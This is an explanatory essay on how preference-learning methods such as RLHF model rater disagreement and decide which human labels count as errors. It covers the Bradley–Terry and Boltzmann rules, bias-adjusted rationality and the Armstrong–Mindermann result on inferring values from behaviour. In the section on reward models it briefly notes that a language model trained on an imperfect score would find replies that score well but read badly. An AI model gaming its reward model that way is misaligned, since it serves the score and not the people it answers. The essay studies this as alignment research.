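# Rater noise models as standards of correctness in preference learning

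## How a learning system comes to treat a human judgment as a mistake

Preference learning methods train AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use them mainly to turn large language models, which generate text by predicting the next word, into useful assistants. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters (also annotators or labelers) compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. Each mark is called a label. Developers train a second model to predict these labels, then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model predicts raters will prefer.

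Raters disagree with one another, and quite often with themselves when asked the same question again. So a developer needs a noise model, an account of how labels relate to what the system should learn and how they can be wrong. Whether the noise model is an explicit equation or just a practice such as taking the majority vote, it determines which human judgments the system will treat as mistakes.

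### From comparisons to a trained system

The modern version of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. Nobody had a good formula for scoring backflips, but people can recognize one. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network, called the reward model, gave every clip a score, and training adjusted the network until its scores predicted people's choices. Meanwhile, the robot's controller learned by trial and error to get higher scores from the reward model.

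Five years later OpenAI applied the same method to a language model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good replies for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's own replies, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the language model to score highly on it. Raters preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. What the labels contain matters partly because a fairly small number of them can have more effect than a hundredfold difference in model size.

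*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how the reward model usually works. Engineers replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. Training then raises that number for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, predicts that a rater is more likely to pick a reply the further its score is ahead. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every reply's score would change no prediction. The last stage trains the language model to produce replies that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Because the score is imperfect, the language model would otherwise find replies that score well but read badly. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model but keeps the same assumption about how raters choose.

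A preference label records which reply a rater chose, but not why. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments of chatbot replies, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One reply is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second, perhaps because of the name or perhaps because of the caveat, and the label would be the same in either case.

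*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers only work in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective". Taken literally, this means a label cannot be wrong, because there is no other standard to compare it with. In mathematics and programming, a developer can check the answer or run the code, and some training now uses such checks instead of raters. No such check exists for tone, or for how cautious to be with a worried patient.

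### Ten raters and a medical question

Suppose someone writes that they have had a headache for three days and asks whether to see a doctor. Reply A is short and confident. It says the cause is probably tension, recommends a painkiller, and says no appointment is needed. Reply B is hedged. It says tension is the most likely cause, lists symptoms that would call for a doctor, and adds that a chatbot cannot examine anyone. Of ten raters who compare the replies, seven prefer A and three prefer B.

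No single pair of scores can agree with all ten labels, because either A scores higher or it doesn't. If the designers assume that raters always pick the reply with the higher score, no reward model can fit these labels. They must instead assume that some labels are mistakes, that raters choose partly by chance, or that the labels reflect more than one set of scores.

Conflict like this is normal. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two preference datasets with several raters per pair. After setting aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences, they found raters on opposite sides in about 39% of one dataset and 24% of the other. Carelessness is not the only cause. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from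 Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent.

In the simplest noise model, each rater independently marks the wrong reply with a fixed probability ε. When seven of ten raters prefer A and three prefer B, the probability of those labels is proportional to (1 − ε)⁷ε³ if A is better, because the model treats the three votes for B as mistakes. If B is better, the seven votes for A are the mistakes, and the probability is proportional to (1 − ε)³ε⁷. The ratio of the first probability to the second is ((1 − ε)/ε)⁴, so the ten labels are 6,561 times more likely if A is better than if B is when ε is 0.1, and 256 times more likely when ε is 0.2.

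The near-certainty drawn from a 7–3 split therefore comes mostly from three assumptions: that one reply is better, that every rater is equally likely to make a mistake, and that raters make mistakes independently. Ten labels on a single pair can hardly test any of these assumptions.

People who use such models generally pick ε instead of measuring it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a training objective that corrects for flipped labels and puts realistic flip rates between 5% and 20%. At 50% the correction fails because the labels carry no information. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice is. Half of those random answers pick the better clip by chance, so the assumption implies 5% wrong labels for the most obvious pairs.

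### Wrong by what standard?

The standard of correctness is whatever a label must match to avoid being an error. A labeling error is a label that a given noise model or procedure treats as failing to match that standard. Definitions of noise usually introduce a standard with little comment. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as "any unwanted variation that obscures the true label of a piece of data", but this definition doesn't specify who finds the variation unwanted or what makes a label true. The same paper treats disagreement that comes from raters' personal beliefs as signal, so it doesn't count every dissenting label as noise.

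In a simulation, programmers can easily supply a standard of correctness. *B-Pref* (2021) tests learning methods on artificial raters, some perfectly consistent, others short-sighted or prone to flip their answers. Each rater judges by a reward function the programmers wrote, so a flipped answer is clearly an error. No one has written a reward function for checking the answers of the ten people reading about headaches.

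Researchers who work with real labels tend to assume that each one has a true preference behind it. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this assumption about a "true preference" they call unobserved, and define noise as the probability that the label differs from it. They ran Cleanlab, a software tool that flags suspect labels, on five public datasets. Without any further input from the raters, it flagged 1.44% of the labels in one dataset and 47.77% in another.

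For their main tests, the team needed correct labels to score against. They took three of the datasets from their survey of noise, converted the existing ratings to high or low, treated the resulting labels as correct, and deliberately flipped some of them. A rating from HelpSteer, one of the three, could therefore be a suspected error in the survey and part of the ground truth in the experiment. This is ordinary practice, and it is hard to see how else to run a controlled test, but success at undoing artificial flips is weak evidence that the flagged labels were mistakes.

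The running example shows how far the count can move while the ten labels stay exactly as they are.

| Rule | What a label must match | Labels that count as errors |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | The reply most raters chose, A | 3 |
| The three who chose B are far more reliable | The reply that wins once reliable raters count for more, B | 7 |
| The designers fixed B as the answer in advance | The designers' answer | 7 |
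| Each rater takes a second look, and two withdraw their label | The rater's own later judgment | 2 |
| Every view is kept | Nothing beyond the view the rater gave | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting, the top row, as standard in reward modeling. They object that it treats dissent as noise, although most of the disagreements they studied came from causes such as vague prompts or different preferences about length. Their objection only partly fits the headache case, because A and B differ in what they tell a patient to watch for as well as in length and manner.

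The two withdrawals in the fourth row are invented and, if anything, too few. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they know about a user, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They favored the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better." The researchers responded by testing their model only on the strong preferences.

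Raters can change their minds without having made a mistake. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a rater who scored the same images six months apart gave noticeably different scores to some of them. After examining those cases, the researchers concluded that the rater had become better at spotting errors of representation, and described the change as "refinement of judgement rather than random noise". On that reading, the earlier scores were honest reports of what the rater could see at the time. Whether they count as errors depends on whether the target is the rater's earlier view or the later one.

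Changing the standard can also change what seems to cause errors. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analyzed a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another, then reviewed the labels two months later. The team counted errors in two ways, once as labels that departed from the consensus and once as labels that the rater who gave them later rejected. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error by the first count, but roughly a third lower odds by the second. The team derived its measure of ambiguity from the labels themselves, which may explain some of this difference. Still, the first count would support removing ambiguous items to reduce errors, while the second would support keeping them.

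Deciding that a label is an error is separate from deciding to discard it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still better to keep than to drop.

### Four things "what raters approve" can mean

"What raters approve" can mean at least four things, and the rules in the table do not all use the same meaning. When designers overrule a label, RLHF may therefore still be training the system to do what raters approve, in another sense of the phrase.

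The most literal standard of correctness is recorded approval, meaning what the rater actually marked. Ouyang and colleagues stay close to this standard when they say their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to "human values" in any broader sense.

A rater's label may or may not reflect a settled view, one the rater would give again next week or under a different wording. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a PRISM rater who saw the same exchange three times, a user saying hello and a chatbot greeting them back, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They class this as a non-attitude, a term from survey research for an answer with no opinion behind it. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.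 They think this rater was weighing real considerations, such as whether the reply was balanced or evasive, and gave more weight to a different one each time. A label can misreport a settled view, but if the rater has none, it is not obvious what the label got wrong.

A rater's judgment can also be compared with the group's view. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes matching one person's preferences from satisfying the combined preferences of many. A rater who chose B can report their own view accurately and still disagree with the combined view of the ten raters. That combined view depends on a rule for combining their preferences, and the raters were never asked to choose one in the comparison task.

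The fourth is idealized approval, which is what a rater would approve under better conditions, such as full information or careful reflection. Suppose that the seven who chose A did not know why the symptoms listed in B matter, and would have switched had they known. Their labels match their recorded and perhaps their settled approval, but not their idealized approval. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical survey of what AI systems might align with, notes that designers must apply a "corrective lens or filter" to get from observed to informed preferences, and that the approach is then "no longer strictly empiricist". Someone has to decide what counts as being informed, because counting labels cannot determine it.

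The labels also won't show which of the four should take priority when they conflict. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises this problem for preferences in general: if people have preferences at several levels, it is unclear which level has authority, and a snapshot may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments.

A standard of correctness goes beyond *recorded* approval if a rater can mark a reply as better and still be wrong. Any noise model that allows for errors in the raters' own labels meets this condition, more or less by definition. A standard goes beyond approval *altogether* if a label could be wrong even when everyone concerned approves the choice in all four senses: on the record, on a second look, as a group, and with full information.

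In the headache case, the strong claim would mean that B was the correct answer even though all ten raters and the designers would still prefer A after learning everything relevant, perhaps because patients who read B fare better. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* lists one such target, what is best for a person "objectively speaking". A gold label, an answer that designers fix in advance and check raters against, might express such a standard. It might equally express only the designers' own approval in place of the raters', and the dataset would look the same either way. Getting from the weak claim to the strong one therefore takes a further argument, and the metaethical dispute over whether anything is good regardless of what people approve begins only at that step.

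## The Boltzmann rule: errors as departures from a hidden value

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis of a reward model, assumes that every reply has a value and that raters usually pick the reply that has more of it. If r(A) and r(B) are the values of two replies, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B)))

This is the two-option case of a broader assumption called Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution from statistical mechanics. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0, raters choose at random. As β grows, the probability that they pick the more valuable reply approaches 1.

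With β = 1, raters pick B, the lower-valued option, about 27% of the time when the two values differ by 1 and about 5% of the time when they differ by 3. Disagreement should therefore be most common when the values are close, whereas under the simple noise model with a fixed ε, raters have the same error rate on every pair.

In the headache example, the odds are 7 to 3 for A, so β times the gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If β = 1, A is ahead by 0.85. This is weak evidence, because the ten labels are only about 2.3 times as likely with that gap as they would be if the replies were equally good. A fixed error rate gave near-certainty, but the Boltzmann rule does not, because it allows for replies of nearly equal value, which split the vote.

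### A small difference or a careless rater?

A gap of 0.5 at β = 2 also produces a 73–27 split, because β and the gap enter the formula only as a product. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same trade-off in terms of temperature, which is 1/β. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every gap, so if raters labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time, their accuracy falls to 75%. For the headache replies, a gap of 0.85 at β = 1 fits as well as a gap of 8.5 at β = 0.1. The 7–3 vote could come from careful raters who saw little difference between the replies, or from careless raters who mostly missed a large difference.

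More labels can't separate β from the scale of the values, because multiplying every value by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every predicted probability the same. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which estimates a separate β for each worker, avoids this ambiguity by fixing the scale of the values. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) reports the same ambiguity for players in competitive games, where a wrong guess about their randomness makes all the recovered rewards too large or too small. The probabilities also stay the same if β and the values both change sign, which matters for an impossibility theorem about inferring values and mistakes together.

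If β is the same for every pair, the ambiguity does little harm, since the order of the replies doesn't change. It causes problems when β varies from pair to pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard because the replies are close in value from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. A fluent answer with one subtly false claim may be much worse than the other reply, but raters in a hurry will still split almost evenly, and a Bradley–Terry fit will then give the two nearly equal scores.

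Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is the best of three replies, B is second and C is worst. Raters pick A over B 52% of the time, A over C 52% of the time, and B over C 62% of the time, because C's faults stand out next to B. The majority is right on every pair, but a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A. When each pair gets the same number of comparisons, the fit ranks replies by their total wins, and for every hundred comparisons per pair B has 110 wins to A's 104. Xing gives an example with this structure and proves that unlimited data would not correct the ranking. Low attention also increases the number of labels a developer needs to tell which of two replies is better; halving β quadruples it.

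Xing defines the hidden value as the evaluation that "the principal wants the human to apply" after taking in everything relevant, where the principal is whoever the labels are for. A rater could therefore take in everything relevant, stand by the label, and still be in error by the principal's criterion.

### Is the 27% a mistake?

Building a scale from inconsistent choices long predates machine learning. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered a person comparing samples of handwriting and giving different answers about the same pair on different days. He supposed that the excellence a person perceives in each sample fluctuates, and placed the samples on a scale so that the fluctuations formed a bell curve. He called this scale "at best an artificial construct" and chose its unit by convention, much as later researchers fix β.

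Thurstone did not think the minority answers were wrong. An experimenter can check comparisons of weights on a balance, but handwriting has no such check, and Thurstone wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that there can be "no objective criterion" for the correctness of each judgment. The proportions in his formula are proportions of similar judgments, not correct ones. Two pages later, though, he describes the same law as dealing with "errors of judgment", so it was ambiguous from the beginning whether minority answers counted as errors.

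The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce based a general version on the axiom that adding a third option should not change the odds between the first two. That axiom is questionable when options resemble each other. If a developer adds a near-copy of B, the hedged headache reply, the formula predicts that A's share will fall from 70% to 54%, but the copy would probably take its votes mainly from B.

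Economists gave the formula a different meaning. As Daniel McFadden recounts in Access Magazine, he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to explain choices by people whose tastes differ. Each person picks what suits them best. The economist cannot observe each person's tastes, so the probabilities come from how tastes vary across the population. This approach became known as random utility theory.

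The same equation can be read in two ways. With a gap of 1 and β = 1, raters pick B 27% of the time. On the first reading, these raters slipped and their labels are mistakes. On the second, each rater compared r(A) + e(A) with r(B) + e(B), where e stands for everything that influenced the rater but that the researcher did not record. If the e terms follow a Gumbel distribution, the probabilities are the same 73% and 27%, but none of the labels is a mistake. Raters chose B when unrecorded considerations outweighed the gap; for example, the three raters who chose B may each have had a relative whose headache turned out to be serious.

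Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula for RLHF by assuming that each reply has a fixed true value and that each rater adds a personal "bias" to it. Calling this extra term a "taste" would leave the derivation unchanged, but raters' departures from the fixed value would no longer count as errors. They also note that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random.

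The reward model is the same whether the votes for B were slips or reflected real differences between people, but the distinction matters when a developer trains a chatbot to maximize the model's scores. If the votes were slips, a chatbot that always gives reply A does better than the raters' own choices. If they reflected real differences, always giving A fails three people in ten, and the chatbot might do better to ask a question first. Showing the same raters the same pair again would help somewhat to distinguish the two cases, because slips should come and go while settled tastes should not. It would not be decisive, because Thurstone's observer also gave different answers on different days, and Thurstone did not consider this a mistake.

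Even on the first reading, the standard stays close to what raters approve of. If the rule is true and β is positive, raters pick the more valuable reply more than half the time, so with enough labels on a pair, the majority is right. A developer who relies on the rule can overrule the three people who chose B, but has no grounds to say that most raters are wrong about most things.

### Deriving the exponential

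Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify this curve in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Many patterns of choice can fall short of the best available reward by the same average amount. Under the principle of maximum entropy, a modeler who knows only that amount picks the most random pattern, to avoid assuming anything more. The result is the Boltzmann rule, with one value of β for each possible shortfall. For two options whose rewards differ by 1, an average shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.5 to β = 0. Larger shortfalls make β negative, which describes a person who tends to pick the worse option.

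Jeon and colleagues say this adds no other assumptions about the person's choice, but the derivation already assumes a hidden value, because a shortfall has to be measured against one. It therefore cannot show that such a value exists. It also assumes that the modeler knows only the average shortfall. If the modeler also knows that raters favor long replies, the most random pattern is no longer a neutral guess.

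The argument is also weaker than it seems for pairwise comparisons. With only two options, the average shortfall already determines how often the person picks each one, so maximizing entropy adds nothing. It matters only when there are three or more options, or when the modeler constrains the average shortfall over many pairs together. Constraining the pairs together gives them all a single β, but it assumes that only the overall average matters, not which pairs people get wrong.

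Xing motivates the same curve by instead assuming that attention takes effort and that raters allocate it sensibly. β is then the inverse of the cost of information. A rater who misses a subtle flaw has made a choice that is wrong by the standard of full information but reasonable given how long the flaw would have taken to find. Such a choice doesn't fit neatly under either reading.

Some researchers add a fixed share of random answers to the Boltzmann rule. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% share, which changes the probability of choosing A to 0.9 times the Boltzmann probability, plus 0.05. For the headache replies, this raises the estimated gap only from 0.85 to about 0.96. The addition matters more when one reply is far ahead. If A leads by 8, the chance of a vote for B is about 1 in 3,000 under the plain rule, and a single stray click can change the estimated scores a lot. With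 the random share, that chance never drops below 5%, so the click has much less effect. A random answer that happens to match the hidden value does not count as a labeling error, even though the rater made no judgment.

### What happens when β is wrong

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much harm a wrong β does. They simulated people giving feedback to a robot that navigates a grid of colored squares, then compared learning with the default β = 1, with a β fitted to data, and with the true β. Overestimating people's rationality did far more damage than underestimating it. If the true rewards of two paths differ by 1, the probability of someone picking the worse path is 27% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5. A robot that assumes the higher β will therefore nearly rule out the true reward function after one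 such mistake. The robot also chose from a fixed list of 1,000 reward functions, so it could not rescale the rewards to compensate for a wrong β.

The team then simulated people with systematic biases, which the Boltzmann rule does not describe. Fitting β still helped when the simulated people were shortsighted, though a robot that knew the actual bias often did much better. Fitting β made no difference when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In a study with seven human participants, it improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, because participants answered those almost perfectly.

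To fit β, Ghosal and colleagues told people what to value and watched how well they pursued it. Because the experimenters supplied the values, they could separate β from the gap, which are otherwise known only as a product. They concede that this method assumes a reward function can be "incepted" into someone's head. For the headache replies, someone would have to tell raters how much a warning is worth compared with brevity, which is what the labels were supposed to reveal.

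### Lowering β for suspected bias

A recent proposal gives each label its own β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to judge how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the chosen answer. The higher that probability D, the lower the β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so β drops steeply from near 1 to near 0 as the chance of bias passes 40%. A label with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.998, and one with a 60% chance gets 0.002.

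The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions that psychologists and computer scientists designed to provoke known biases. One is the Linda problem, in which most people say that a woman with an activist past is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The researchers generated the labels themselves, without human raters, and three labels favored the biased answer for every one that favored the correct answer. On a dataset covering 29 biases, a model trained with the adjusted β answered 67.6% of test questions correctly, up from 42.4% before training. Models trained with a fixed β answered about 1.7% correctly.

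The fixed-β models did badly at every value tested, from 0.1 to 1. This is to be expected, because changing β for all labels mostly rescales the scores, and the biased answer still leads three votes to one. The judge also had to look at the chosen answer. In a smaller dataset, adjusting only for whether the question invited bias left accuracy at 9.4%, about the same as no adjustment, while adjusting based on the answer raised it to 54.6%.

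The gains depended on how often the judge recognized each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it recognized more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four it recognized less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where they were consistently wrong, and they chose k and θ by how well the result separated correct answers from biased ones.

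In this experiment, what counted as a bias was decided first by the people who built the datasets and then by a language model corrected to agree with them. That seems fine for the Linda problem, because probability theory settles the answer whatever raters think. Other cases are less clear, such as the tendency to feel losses more than equal gains, which Horter and colleagues mention. Someone with this tendency may be misjudging their own interests or may simply hate losing things. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This is a good reply for questions with a known answer, but most requests to a chatbot don't have one.

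In the headache example, suppose the judge sees a preference for the short, confident reply as a sign of overconfidence, and gives the seven labels for A a 60% chance of bias and the three labels for B a 20% chance. With the settings above, the best fit moves from A ahead by 0.85 to B ahead by nearly 6. That result may be right, but it would come from the judge's view of confident replies and go against the view of most of the raters. The plain Boltzmann rule, with one positive β for everyone, could not put B ahead with these labels.

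A low β is also an odd way to represent bias, because it describes a rater who answers at random, and biased raters are often predictable. In effect, the method discards suspect labels instead of working out what the rater would have said without the bias.

### Objections to the rule, and what defenders can say

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want researchers to look past Boltzmann rationality, partly because people make predictable errors. People anchor on the first number they hear and respond to how a question is framed. Adding randomness to a model of perfect choice doesn't capture these errors. A modeler could add known biases to the model, but would then mistake any bias left out for a value.

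They also object to the assumption that every option has a value on a single scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If such people split evenly between the two, a Bradley–Terry fit assigns both the same value. But if the values were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad should make moving the better choice, and for many people it would not.

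Another objection is that "better" is too thin a concept. People's reasons for choosing involve concepts such as honesty or health, which partly describe a thing and partly evaluate it. Labels don't record these reasons, so the score of the hedged headache reply is a poor guide to what raters would say about a cautious reply that leaves out the symptoms. The suggested alternative is to model choice as a process in which people evaluate options under several concepts, weigh those evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide.

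Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to model mistakes with resource rationality, which treats many apparent biases as sensible uses of limited time and attention. A system built on it would give more weight to choices people made after longer thought, and would tie preferences to how people would act if they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". Because this standard is idealized approval, resource rationality would let designers depart further from recorded approval than the plain Boltzmann rule does.

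Defenders of the Boltzmann rule can reasonably reply that simple models keep learning tractable. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, grant that this is the main reason researchers use them, though they argue for models of people that are personal, sensitive to context and able to change over time. The results on shortsighted people also show that a false model can work better with a well-chosen β than with a carelessly chosen one.

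Another reply is that the exact curve hardly matters. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model used to pick the best response only has to rank responses correctly, and that an ordinary classifier can do this without the Bradley–Terry assumption. This answers worries about the shape of the noise, but it doesn't help when most raters share a bias, because then the order itself is wrong, or when two options have no order.

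A defender could also adopt the economists' reading, that r merely summarizes how people tend to choose. Complaints about unmodeled biases are then much weaker, because a summary of choices can include biased ones without being false. But on that reading the votes for B were never errors, so a developer needs some other reason to train a chatbot to give everyone reply A.

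## Inferring values and mistakes together from behavior

A developer who distrusts the Boltzmann rule could try to learn how raters go wrong instead of assuming a pattern of errors. The developer would then have to infer from the same labels both what raters value and how their choices depart from it. Most of the theory on this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behavior. A rater comparing two replies is a simple case of such an agent, because the only actions are to pick one reply or the other.

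### A complete table of behavior

Even unlimited data may not be enough to infer what a person wants from their behavior. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano, first author of the backflip study, imagines having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes the practical obstacles, but he considers it wide open.

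For the headache replies, the table would hold each rater's answer to every pair, in every mood and after every explanation. It might show that a rater who picked A, the confident reply, would switch to B after hearing why the listed symptoms matter, then switch back after reading a complaint about timid chatbots. The table doesn't mark one switch as a correction and the other as a lapse. In a sense it already contains the rater's idealized approval, but someone has to specify which rows count as ideal.

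A model that predicted human behavior perfectly would lead to "human mimicry and no farther", in Christiano's words, so the usual engineering goal of more accurate predictions is not enough here. To do better than its raters, an assistant needs to know which parts of their behavior not to copy, and only the error model provides that information. Simple error models have worked well enough in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

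The model that predicts behavior most accurately can have the wrong values. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal can predict less accurately if it is slightly wrong about how the person plans.

### Any values fit any behavior

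*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a formal version of this worry. It describes a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behavior, and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The person's behavior is π = p(R). The observer knows π perfectly and wants to recover p and R.

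Someone could claim that a rater who always picks the more confident reply actually values hedged replies, or replies that mention elephants. Either claim fits the observed behavior if the rater's planner ignores the reward function it is given and always outputs "pick the confident reply". The same construction works for any behavior and any reward function, which proves the theorem; Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

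Whatever an assistant does, it falls short of the best policy under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Observation cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the observed behavior.

A planner that ignores its input is a silly explanation of a person, and scientists usually dismiss silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Most of the paper therefore concerns three silly explanations that are nearly as simple as possible. The table shows these three and a more sensible one for the rater above, using a hypothetical 100 pairs in which the confident reply is the more accurate one 70 times.

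| Explanation | What the rater values | How the rater chooses | Errors in 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner | Nothing | Picks the confident reply regardless of values | 0 |
| Greedy planner | Picking the confident reply | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 0 |
| Anti-greedy planner | Avoiding the confident reply | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | 100 |
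| A more sensible account | Accuracy | Mistakes confidence for accuracy | 30 |

All four explanations predict the same 100 labels, and would predict the same next thousand.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. In any explanation that fits the behavior, running the planner on the reward function produces that behavior. So no such explanation can be shorter than the shortest program for the behavior, apart from the few lines needed to run the planner on the reward function.

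The three silly explanations come close to that limit. To get the indifferent planner, a programmer takes a program for the behavior, adds an instruction to ignore the reward function, and sets the reward to zero everywhere. For the greedy planner, the programmer writes a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, then adds the instruction "take the action with the highest reward". The anti-greedy version puts a minus sign on both the reward function and the planner.

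Even if (p, R) is a sensible explanation of the behavior, (−p, −R) fits equally well, where −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. The flipped pair is about as simple as the original. The sign ambiguity in the Boltzmann rule is a special case of this. The labels cannot determine whether β is positive, so a developer who treats it as positive is making an assumption.

Other measures of simplicity do not seem to help much. If the measure counts running time as well as length, the indifferent planner is still near the minimum, and so are the other two with an extra technical assumption. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favors a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favors the greedy planner.

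The last step of the argument is weaker, because an explanation can be nearly as simple as the simplest one and still be much less probable. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability. If the sensible account were the shortest program for the behavior, and its flipped version needed 20 more bits, the sensible account would start out about a million times more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible account to be much longer than the shortest program, which they only conjecture.

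They support it by pointing out how much a sensible account has to specify, such as why anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on what people will pay) seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that thousands of years of study have not produced a simple recipe. These are good reasons to think the sensible account is complicated, but they don't show that something simpler produces the same behavior. A similar argument would cause trouble for physics, where a "law" that lists everything that happens fits all observations, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless there.

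Armstrong's later post *Preferences and biases, the information argument* gives a better reason, which is that biases and preferences carry more information than behavior does. A program can reproduce the rater's choices without specifying whether the liking for confident replies is a bias or a value. The sensible account has to specify this, so it should be longer unless the behavior somehow determines the answer. This argument is plausible but still not a proof.

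Program length also depends on the programming language. A rigged language could encode the whole sensible account as the single character "0". Switching languages changes any program's length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. The theorem about simplicity covers only "reasonable" languages, where operations such as ignoring an input or adding a minus sign are short. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, suggests that evolved empathy makes the sensible reading of other people easy for humans, even though it would be long to write out for a machine.

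### Normative assumptions, and evidence other than behavior

The theorem allows any planner. A developer who insists that the planner is the Boltzmann rule with a positive β rules out most of the strange explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. *Normative assumptions: regret*, another of Armstrong's posts, defines the term as an assumption that distinguishes between two planner–reward pairs that produce the same behavior. It need not be a moral principle. For example, "Raters never value a confident tone for its own sake" would qualify. Armstrong adds that such assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward, not a way of finding a reward that already existed.

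In his example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and sounds happy with the sword and unhappy with the phone. If expressions of regret are accurate, this person prefers the sword. That assumption still allows an odd explanation, that the person wanted to lie about preferring the sword and was extremely bad at lying. More observations and a preference for simplicity can make that explanation unlikely. But people also say polite things to relatives who give them presents, so the assumption needs a complicated account of when to believe them.

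Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of David Hume's is–ought problem. Hume argued that we can't conclude what ought to be from what is without some further assumption. Here, behavior is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The comparison is a little loose, because what a person wants could be an ordinary but hidden psychological fact. A developer introduces the "ought" by deciding that an assistant should serve that want, so the theorem alone has few implications for metaethics.

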